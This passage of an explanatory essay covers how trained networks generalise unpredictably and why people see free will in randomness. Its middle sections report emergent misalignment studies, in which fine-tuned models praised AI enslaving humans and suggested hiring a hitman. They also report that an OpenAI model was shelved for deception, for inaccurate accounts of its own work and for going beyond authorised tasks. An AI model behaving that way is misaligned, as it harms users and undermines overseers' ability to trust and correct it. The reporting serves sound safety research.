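So the examples alone don't determine the network's answer to a new case, which also depends on some other feature of the training. For example, a tiny network might compute bx + cx², with training adjusting b and c to fit the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network always passes through (0, 0), and its squared error at 1 is (b + c − 1)². A small change in b affects this error exactly as much as the same change in c, so training moves both by the same amount until the network fits both points perfectly. If b and c start at 0, they both end at ½, and the network's answer at 2 is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. If b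 starts at 0.6 and c at 0, each rises by 0.2, and the answer at 2 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4.

Developers usually set a real network's starting numbers pseudorandomly, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently. They could remove the ambiguity in the tiny example by allowing only straight lines, since x is the only one that passes through both points. But a network limited to straight lines would be useless for language.

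The same thing happens with words. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a model that his team trained to give old names for birds. In every training example, a user asked for a bird's name and the model gave one that was common in the nineteenth century but isn't now. Afterwards, when asked about a recent invention, the model might mention the electric telegraph, and it expressed nineteenth-century views about women. The examples fit an assistant that uses old names for birds, but they also fit one that is living in the nineteenth century. Evans says his team discovered this by accident, and that it happens with some models and not others.

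### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case from the same group, extending work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so in more than 80% of new coding tasks.

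The fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model. The researchers chose the questions for this test, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

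In control experiments, fine-tuning on similar code without the flaws did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for teaching. So the flawed code alone can't fully explain the effect. It also seems to matter what kind of assistant would add flaws without being asked.

The 6,000 examples are equally consistent with an assistant that is malicious only when writing code and one that is malicious in general, just as the two points are consistent with both x and x². Evans suggests that training favours the generally malicious assistant because the narrow one is an odd character. The text the model first learned from would contain hardly anyone who sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else. He says researchers don't have a full explanation.

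Evans also says that, before announcing the result, his team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict it, and the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by another team, describes the respondents as experts and says they found the result highly unexpected. A small survey is modest evidence, but Evans also doesn't know of any theoretical argument that predicted the effect, and Betley and colleagues write that it was "surprising even to researchers in the field".

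Later work makes the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues had followed the training of one open-source model step by step and doubted that stopping early would be enough. The two groups studied different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

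*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation. It reports that the same bad content causes much more misalignment when the training examples are requests for advice, like the test questions, than when they are pieces of code to complete. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that a model fine-tuned on sequences of numbers such as 666 and 911 gave more misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Regularities like these may let researchers predict the effect in future, though it is much easier to explain a result afterwards than to forecast it.

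### Grown or built?

Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that AI systems like these are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares developers to someone growing a plant, who chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, use the same image in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

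Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers won't reliably get the goals they train for. They compare training to natural selection, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness when sweet foods usually provided energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that provide almost none.

Developers can reply that they shape a model much more deliberately than a gardener shapes a plant. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which covers, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Both companies train their models towards these documents. The documents only show what the companies want, and Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that training may not always work as intended. But there is other evidence that deliberate shaping works. Before Betley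 and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it gave no misaligned answers to their questions, which would be unlikely for a model trained only to predict text from the internet.

The contrast Amodei draws also doesn't hold for every ordinary program. He writes that when an ordinary program does something, it is because a human specifically programmed it in. But someone who writes Rule 30 has programmed the rule without specifically programming the millionth cell of the centre column. Amodei seems to recognise this in a footnote, which lists cellular automata, the family of programs that includes Rule 30, among the systems we understand in principle but not in detail. People write cellular automata by hand, so being hard to predict can't be what makes a neural network grown.

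A better reason for the word is that a person wrote the rule that Rule 30 follows at every step, whereas training produced most of what a network does. But the comparison with a plant understates what people contribute. A tomato seed already contains instructions that no gardener wrote. A network starts with more or less random numbers, so any order it ends up with comes from the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Developers chose all three, although much of the data is text by people who had no idea it would be used to train a machine.

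Amodei also calls the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. This may be true of its extent, but people often make useful things before understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. The chemists still made aspirin on purpose, and they could find out what it did by giving it to patients. Developers learn about their models in roughly the same way, by trying them out.

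### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's average error remarkably well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, uses the formula

L = aC^b + c,

where L is the average error on text, C is the amount of computing used in training, b is a negative number, and c is the error that would remain however much computing was used. OpenAI found a, b and c from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the formula predicted GPT-4's final error accurately.

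But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If it falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the model's typical probability for the correct next fragment rises from e^−2, or about 13.5%, to e^−1.9, or about 15%. The developers can't tell from that change whether the model has learned to do long division. OpenAI also managed to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on a task that involved judging whether a past decision was sensible, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

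Forecasting bad behaviour before training is harder still. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of examples and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception. They asked forecasters, who could see the examples and a description of the model, whether each failure would become clearly more common. One of their measures is the probability that a forecaster rated an increase as more likely in a case where the failure did increase than in a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

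Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.80. A language model rates how strongly the examples encourage bad behaviour, and the system combines this rating with how common each failure was in earlier experiments and how often the model being tested already chose bad answers. The result is more impressive because they tested the system on five models that were more capable than any used to build it. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, it was still wrong about 30% of the time. The failures were answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation.

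Forecasts improve once developers can test the trained model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one subject and measured how often they gave bad advice about others. If p is the rate of unsafe answers on the subject used in training and q is the rate on another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p).

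Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of home repair questions. For a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the home repair figure would be about 34%.

For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes from different companies fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted results for a model they had left out of the calculation, the median R² (where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. They could also change the slope, β. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So developers may be able to limit how far bad behavior spreads. But the formula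 requires p, which developers can find only by training the model and testing it.

### Rare failures

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of being caught in 1,000 tests, and would misbehave about 100 times in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. They estimate the probability that each request would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows.

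For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the chance will be 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. Someone who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

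This method assumes that the test requests come from the same mixture as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can fail if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. One of Evans's experiments shows how odd that input could be. His team fine-tuned a model on ordinary recipes, except that the ones with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when a user asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A tester who never mentioned the sea might have concluded that the model was safe.

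To reduce this problem, OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use. The Decoder reports that the method held up, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it becomes less informative for very rare events. The method also predicts the model's behaviour by running the model, much as we find a distant cell of Rule 30 by running the rule.

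### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

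Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was done. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits. Training against laziness may have caused the overreach, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the cancellation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the same underlying model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour.

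OpenAI had chosen the training but had to test the model to find out how it behaved. It then rejected the result, as Sims rejected his falling towers, and set out to change it. Developers don't always find out in time to do this. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a model without safeguards might be. The models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended, and its staff were already using them in their work.

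### Which parts are designed?

The dachshund is a useful comparison. Breeders wanted a dog that could follow a badger into its burrow, so they kept breeding from dogs with short legs. They knew nothing about the genes involved, but the legs are short because breeders wanted them to be, so it seems fair to call them designed. The same genes are part of the reason dachshunds are prone to slipped discs, which no breeder wanted.

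A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is like the short legs. The developers decided that the model should refuse, trained it to, tested whether it did, and released it on that basis. They can have designed the refusal without knowing which of the model's billions of numbers produce it, though not knowing makes it harder to be sure that the model will refuse every time. The wording of a particular refusal is different, because they usually don't choose or foresee it.

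Developers design a network's internal methods less than its general conduct, because they mostly don't know what those methods are. But they can sometimes find one and change it. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that one of their models had learned in training. They deliberately strengthened it, and the model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researchers designed that behavior, even though they hadn't designed the feature behind it.

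The advice to hire a hitman is more like the slipped discs. It resulted from the model, the 6,000 examples and the objective that Betley and colleagues chose, but they did not want it, expect it or know how the network produced it. They designed the advice only in the sense that they designed the training that led to it.

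## Why do people see free will in randomness?

Readers of the unexpected advice to hire a hitman may feel that the model must have decided to turn nasty. Psychologists have used things much simpler than a language model to test whether unpredictability alone encourages people to see a decision behind behavior.

### Keys and triangles

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, first asked people about their own actions. In an online experiment, 249 people from Harvard's pool of volunteers saw either a P or a Q on the screen and pressed that key, 100 times. For some of them the letters alternated, and for the others the computer picked each letter at random. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with four statements about how freely they had chosen. People shown random letters rated their choices as freer, averaging 3.81 compared with 3.41 for alternating letters,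 although both groups had pressed whichever key the screen showed.

Random letters made the task harder because people couldn't prepare for the next one. So half of the participants saw a phrase such as "I'll press P" before each prompt, which removed the difference in speed and accuracy. These participants still felt freer with random letters. The effect did not depend on whether a participant believed in free will.

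The effect is modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone from the random group would give a higher rating than someone from the alternating group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the order of the letters made no difference.

The questions may also explain some of the effect. One of the four statements was about whether the participant could have pressed a different key, and another was about whether her key press was the unavoidable product of earlier events. When P always follows Q, an earlier event does determine the next letter, so a participant who agreed that her key press was unavoidable may have been describing the pattern rather than her freedom. The other two statements were directly about free choice. The random group scored higher on those both with and without the phrase, but neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

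Ebert and Wegner's second experiment depends less on the wording. They asked 299 American online workers to imagine that scientists had discovered two alien species, and showed them a video of each. The aliens were small coloured triangles seen from above, and each made 63 moves in about half a minute. The moves came in blocks of nine, made up of three steps forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests, which can occur in

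9!/(3! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 7,560

different orders. One triangle went through the same order seven times, and the other used a new random order for each block. The computer had picked the repeated order at random too, so the triangles differed only in whether they repeated themselves.

The table gives average ratings out of 5 for the first alien each participant saw. Experiment 2b was a smaller follow-up with 103 participants.

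| Rating | 2a, repeating | 2a, random | 2b, repeating | 2b, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing freely | 2.76 | 3.36 | 2.67 | 3.26 |
| Thoughtful | 2.70 | 3.21 | 2.45 | 3.36 |
| Conscious | 3.14 | 3.33 | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Intentional | 3.04 | 3.26 | 2.89 | 3.30 |
| Intelligent | 2.56 | 2.71 | 2.41 | 2.87 |
| Purposeful | 3.01 | 2.81 | 3.36 | 3.26 |

In experiment 2a, only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Participants thought the random triangle chose more freely and was more thoughtful, but they did not rate it as clearly more intelligent or intentional.

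Those participants may not have been mistaken, because for all they knew, the random alien really did have more freedom. Ebert and Wegner designed experiment 2b to address this. They told participants that the aliens travelled only on flat ground, shown in white, and the white area covered exactly the places the alien would visit. Most participants understood this restriction, but they still rated the random alien as choosing more freely, and as more conscious, more human and more likely to have a soul. The difference in rated intelligence was larger than in 2a and only just missed significance, so a bigger sample might have confirmed it.

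This doesn't quite prove the participants wrong, because the ground limited where the alien could go but not when it stopped or which way it turned first. A prisoner who can't leave the exercise yard can still decide when to walk round it. The better reason to call the ratings a mistake is that a computer program moved both triangles, so neither chose anything. The program presumably used a pseudorandom generator for its shuffling, which would make the "random" triangle as deterministic as the other. Ebert and Wegner expect deterministic behaviour to seem free too if it is complicated enough.

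The participants were volunteers at one university and American online workers who earned 15 or 20 cents each. Ebert and Wegner excluded between 9% and 14% of them, mostly for contradictory answers or unusual speed, and report that including them would not have changed the significance of the main results. The rating scales also mentioned free will, which participants might not have thought of otherwise. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Ebert and Wegner claim only that randomness can contribute to an impression of free will, and only when the behaviour makes sense in its context.

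### Unpredictable gadgets

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, suggest that people ascribe minds to things partly because they want to predict and control them. In one study, 32 people each read about 30 gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. Some read that the owner of Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, can program it either to run away or to jump on her when she presses snooze. Others read that Clocky does one or the other, with no mention of programming.

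Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. Both averages are near the bottom, so people mostly denied that the gadgets had minds, though unpredictability made them deny it a little less firmly. They also rated the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating them higher on everything.

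In another study, 55 museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. A program gave one group five yeses and five noes in random order, and gave the other two groups eight yeses and two noes, or the reverse. Visitors rated the robot's mental qualities at an average of 1.87 out of 5 with an even split, 1.57 with mostly yes and 1.26 with mostly no. The even split scored significantly higher than the other two conditions combined, but not significantly higher than mostly yes alone.

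Waytz and colleagues also kept the behaviour the same and changed the observer's motives. They showed 63 people videos of a robot that stopped just before it finished what it was doing. Some viewers had to predict the ending and earned a dollar for each correct answer. These viewers rated the robot's mental qualities at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for viewers who just watched. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so the difference must have come from the viewers. Either the money or the effort of predicting could have caused it, since the study introduced both together.

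Another study, by Waytz and colleagues, supports the idea that ascribing a mind satisfies the wish to predict. Participants who had to describe a dog, a robot, an alarm clock or moving shapes as if these had human minds felt better able to understand and predict them. The researchers did not test whether the participants' predictions improved.

Researchers scanned the brains of 23 people as they judged whether gadgets had minds of their own. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about other people's minds. But the same region is involved in several other tasks, including processing rewards, so its activity doesn't show on its own that people were attributing minds to the gadgets.

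When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. So an association between being human and being unpredictable may not explain why people see free will in randomness. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, a paper from 2024, likewise notes that people who attribute goals and intentions to a thing assume it is rational, predictable and consistent. Unpredictability may prompt people to look for a mind, but they expect orderly behavior once they think they have found one.

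### A robot that cheats

In 2010, Short, Hart and two colleagues at Yale had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Hart explains in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that each game had 20 rounds, and that with some players the robot cheated in three of them. It either announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand after seeing the player's. Players thought the cheating robot was less fair and honest than one that played properly, but they were more likely to attribute mental states to it.

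The cheating was surprising, but it always favoured the robot. Changing Nico's hand at random would also have surprised people, but it would sometimes have turned a win into a loss. Players may therefore have been responding to an apparent wish to win. Ebert and Wegner avoided this problem by giving their triangles no visible goal.

### Why the inference is tempting

Most people think that nobody could have free will in a fully determined world, so they take free will to require that an action could have gone differently. Ebert and Wegner suggest that people also reason in the other direction, concluding that behaviour was free because it could have gone differently. This doesn't follow, because free will may require other things too.

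Inferring choice from unpredictability works better in ordinary life than this suggests. According to the 2013 review *The psychology of volition*, an outside observer can tell a voluntary act from a reflex because the context does not fully predict the voluntary act. A doctor who taps a patient's knee can predict how the leg will move, but not what the patient will order for lunch. People make choices all day and hardly ever decide by rolling dice, so when a healthy person does something unpredictable, a choice is usually the best explanation. We have no such background knowledge about triangles, so their unpredictability is much weaker evidence that they choose.

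### Turing's emotional concept

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* describes the idea of intelligence as "emotional rather than mathematical". He meant that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He thought we are little tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan. So one person might consider an object intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not. In a 1952 radio discussion he added that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking.

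Turing proposed an experiment in which a poor chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that somebody carries out by hand. Turing had tried a version of this and thought the first player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he had. That player might well see intelligence in moves that the person applying the rules finds tedious to work out.

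Proudfoot argues that Turing held the same view of free will. In a 1951 broadcast, he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, although a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He concluded that a machine that imitates a brain must at least appear to have free will. He said that a roulette wheel or some radium could produce this appearance, but so could a deterministic machine that only looked random. Proudfoot infers that what mattered to Turing was the appearance. She also thinks that when he answered Lovelace by saying that machines often surprised him, he was in effect replacing the question of whether a machine can have free will with whether it can surprise us.

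Proudfoot builds an account from these remarks in which something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. She compares this with colour. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary light, even though its particles have no colour. Likewise, an action could be free even though everything that led to it was determined, so the account is a form of compatibilism.

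The philosopher Jack Copeland, by contrast, takes the broadcast to mean that a machine that only looks random gives a convincing imitation of free will, and he cites Turing's phrase "mere sham". But Turing was considering two possibilities, and he applied the phrase only to the one in which we have free will but our behaviour can't reveal it. So Proudfoot is right that the phrase doesn't show which possibility Turing believed.

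The other possibility Turing raised, that the feeling of free will we all have may be an illusion, is a difficulty for Proudfoot. He said he did not know how to decide between the two. If having free will just meant appearing to have it to normal observers, it's hard to see how everyone could be under an illusion about it. Turing also never called free will an emotional concept, though he did call intelligence one. Proudfoot's account may be worth considering for its own sake, but the evidence that Turing held it is indirect.

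The random triangle also tests how far free will resembles intelligence. Turing thought that we are less likely to see intelligence where there is no plan, and the triangle had none. In experiment 2a, participants did not rate it as significantly more intelligent than the repeating triangle, roughly as Turing would have expected, but they did rate it as freer. If people judged free will the way he thought they judge intelligence, the lack of a plan should have made the triangle seem less free. Perhaps participants imagined a plan, since they also thought the random triangle was more thoughtful.

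### Were the participants mistaken?

When Ebert and Wegner write of "mistaking" randomness for free will, they assume that people can be wrong about whether something is free. If free will were whatever an observer saw, two participants could disagree about whether the triangle was free and neither would be mistaken.

Proudfoot's account avoids this by specifying normal observers and normal conditions. Somebody who calls a white shirt red because they see it under a red lamp is still wrong. For machines, she takes the normal observer from Turing's description of a teacher, who trains a machine over a long period, gradually allows it more choices, and is then surprised by what it does. Ebert and Wegner's participants only watched a video for half a minute and couldn't teach the triangle anything. Their average rating of 3.36 is also only slightly above the middle of the scale, so it's doubtful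 that the triangle appeared free even to them. Someone could therefore accept Proudfoot's account and still think the participants who called the triangle free were mistaken.

*The psychology of volition* remarks about similar experiments that people who follow an instruction could choose not to. Here too, every participant who pressed keys could have pressed the wrong one at any time, whatever order the letters came in. If the two groups were equally free but gave different ratings, at least one of them must have misjudged its freedom. This assumes that feeling freer doesn't make a person freer. Someone who thinks free will depends entirely on people's responses might deny that.

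It is harder to say who the normal observer should be. Turing wanted the teacher to be a competent schoolmaster who was "forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings" of the machine. Such a rule can prevent bias, which is why judges at a wine competition taste without seeing the labels. But the comparison with colour fails here, because a physicist who knows everything about light still sees a tomato as red, whereas Turing thought that someone who learns a machine's rules stops seeing it as intelligent. If the same is true of free will, the account has to prefer the judgement of the person who knows less.

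People's impressions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the thing they are judging. Waytz and colleagues' viewers saw more of a mind in the same robot partly because they were paid a dollar for each correct prediction. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar effect for AI. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that users become more likely to ascribe a mind to an AI system when its output seems to show an understanding of other minds, and that design and perception then reinforce each other.

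If free will depended on such impressions, a company could give its chatbot more free will by rewriting an advertisement. Proudfoot could reply that people who have seen the advertisement are not normal observers. But if most people come to use chatbots sold as companions, these observers will be normal in the sense of being typical. She would then need another reason to discount their judgement, such as that they learned nothing from the advertisement about how the chatbot works.

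These studies of AI don't isolate randomness, because a description or a perceptive answer can suggest a mind even when it is entirely predictable. A cleaner test would show people answers from one language model at several temperatures, which would change only the odds of each word, and ask how freely the model seemed to choose. The temperatures would have to stay low enough for the answers to make sense.

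Some facts about how a system works are irrelevant to judging what it does. A teacher has no reason to think less of a pupil because his brain consists of cells. But if she has praised him for his daring choice of essay subjects and then finds out that he picks them by rolling a die, she would be right to withdraw the praise, because the choices came from the die. Ebert and Wegner did not ask their participants to rate the random triangle again after hearing about the shuffling, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

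## Does unpredictability make a machine free?

A pupil who picks his essay subjects by rolling a die could have written about something else, because the die could have landed differently. In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested that a similar source of chance, "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium", could make a machine seem free. He thought this "not really even necessary", since a deterministic machine can look just as random.

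Turing was explaining how to make a machine appear to have free will. He said that a random element would not solve the main problem, which was how to program a machine to think. In 1950 he had declined to say that such an element gives a computer free will. He gave no reason, but Proudfoot thinks it is easy to guess. A machine that follows a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only if the spin had come out differently, not by choosing to.

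Turing seems to have held another view when he was younger. In an unpublished essay called "Nature of Spirit", he wrote that we have a will that can determine what the atoms do in some part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. Proudfoot notes the resemblance to a 1928 book by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, which Turing had borrowed from his school library. Eddington argued that quantum physics leaves room for free will because physical laws no longer settle what a brain will do. But in both accounts, a will determines what physics leaves open. A lump of radium also leaves events undetermined, but it supplies no will, and Eddington thought it beneath the dignity of the mind to be at the mercy of uncaused impulses.

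By about 1951 Turing wanted random elements for a more practical reason. He suggested giving each learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices. An experimenter could then steer one machine's development by faking the digits at, say, ten important places. About one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would get the same ten digits by chance and develop at least as well. The two machines would make the same ten choices, and it would be odd to call the second one freer just because nobody chose its digits.

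### The luck objection

Philosophers have a general version of this worry, which Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, calls the problem of luck. Suppose Ana has to decide whether to report a colleague who cheats on his expenses, and nothing determines what she will decide.

1. Up to the moment of decision, a world in which Ana reports him and a world in which she keeps quiet can be exactly alike. Her character, her reasons and the care she takes over the decision are the same in both.
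2. So nothing about Ana explains why she does one thing instead of the other.
3. If nothing about her explains the difference, then it is a matter of luck, and she does not control it.
4. Free will requires control over what one does, so this kind of openness does not give her free will.

The objection is even easier to see with a robot that turns left if a radium atom decays in the next minute and right if it doesn't. Any plans the robot has play no part in which way it goes.

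However, chance does not always take control away. A footballer who always shoots to the same side will have her penalties saved, so she might toss a coin before the match to decide where to aim. She controls whether to use the coin and has a good reason to do so. But she would have had more control over the direction of the shot if she had picked a side herself.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Robert Kane, who debates three rivals in *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues. Kane believes that free will exists and requires some choices to be undetermined. His main example is a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to her meeting. Kane suggests that she tries to do both at once, and that each effort interferes with the other, so nothing determines which will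 succeed. Whichever she does, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

Kane compares her to a man who angrily swings his arm at a glass table. Chance events in the man's nerves may affect whether he hits the table hard enough to break it. If it breaks, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he was trying to break it. Kane concludes that an undetermined result can still be the agent's own doing.

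Kane is right about the table, but the man was making only one effort, and the woman is making two. Her compassion explains why she helped, and her ambition would have explained why she left. The luck objection is about why she helped instead of leaving, and her motives don't explain that, because on Kane's account both were present either way. Suppose a neuroscientist had secretly tossed a coin to decide which of her efforts would succeed. She would still have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons, but the toss would have determined which. It is hard to see what a chance event in her brain gives her that the coin toss would not.

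Even if Kane can answer this, his theory doesn't imply that the robot with the radium is free. He requires the chance to arise within a struggle between things an agent is already trying to do, so on his view chance alone would not make a machine free.

Carstensen accepts that some luck remains in any undetermined choice, but proposes that it matters less if people can make decisions about their own motives. Suppose a father snaps at his children about one evening in five. He decides to walk home instead of driving, so that he arrives calmer, and after a month he snaps about one evening in twenty. He still can't settle what will happen on a particular Tuesday, but he has changed the odds. The maker of a roulette wheel also controls the odds of red, but the father is changing his own odds for a reason, which the wheel can't do.

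Carstensen also surveyed non-philosophers, who tended to think that free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. The luck objection therefore does not seem to reflect a common intuition, though this may only mean that most people have never had to explain what chance would add.

### Unpredictability without odds

Radium's decay is unpredictable only in a weak sense, since physicists know the odds exactly. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson agrees that this kind of unpredictability has nothing to do with what most people call freedom. He is interested in a stronger kind, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can reliably assign even probabilities. He wants a definition strict enough to exclude the weather, because when forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

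Aaronson calls this property alone "freedom" and distinguishes it from free will, which he thinks requires it but may require other things as well. The distinction makes part of the subject scientific, because physicists could in principle discover whether any outside observer could calculate reliable odds for what a brain will do. He speculates that brains might amplify tiny quantum events whose odds depend on unknowable details of the early universe, but nobody has shown that they do.

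This stronger unpredictability does not avoid the luck objection. If an engineer replaced the robot's radium with a pebble that gave off clicks with no stable odds, nobody could say even how often the robot would turn left. But its direction would still depend on the pebble, and the robot would have no more control over the pebble than it had over the radium. So Aaronson is right not to treat this property as sufficient for free will. His claim that free will requires it is more controversial, because it means we could not know whether anyone has free will until we knew some obscure facts about physics.

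### Freedom that comes from computation

If chance doesn't produce freedom, the difficulty of computing a deterministic system's behaviour might. Wolfram proposes roughly this in *A New Kind of Science*. He suspects that a brain is computationally irreducible, like Rule 30, and believes that this is the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will". His example is a cellular automaton whose pattern wanders in such a complicated way that he thinks one might well say it "just decides to do this or that".

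Wolfram also argues that, in practice, we see a system as free mainly because we can't readily predict it. If we could, he says, this would show that its behaviour was determined and therefore not free. But he thinks the automaton's behaviour is determined anyway, so irreducibility makes no difference to whether it is free. If being determined rules out freedom, the automaton is not free, however hard it is to predict. If being determined doesn't rule out freedom, a successful prediction would not show that the automaton lacked it.

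Perhaps Wolfram only meant to explain why people seem free, since he usually writes of "apparent" freedom. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, in a passage quoted in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), objected that this doesn't answer whether people are free. He pointed out that a will can seem free without being free, and that Wolfram never says our decisions really are free.

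Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers the problem from the point of view of the "decider", his word for anything that makes decisions, including a computer program. With the same diagonal argument that defeats a universal predictor of programs, he shows that any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide, whether or not the deciders are deterministic. In general, then, deciders can't find out what they will decide with less work than deciding takes, and their decisions will seem open to them until they have finished.

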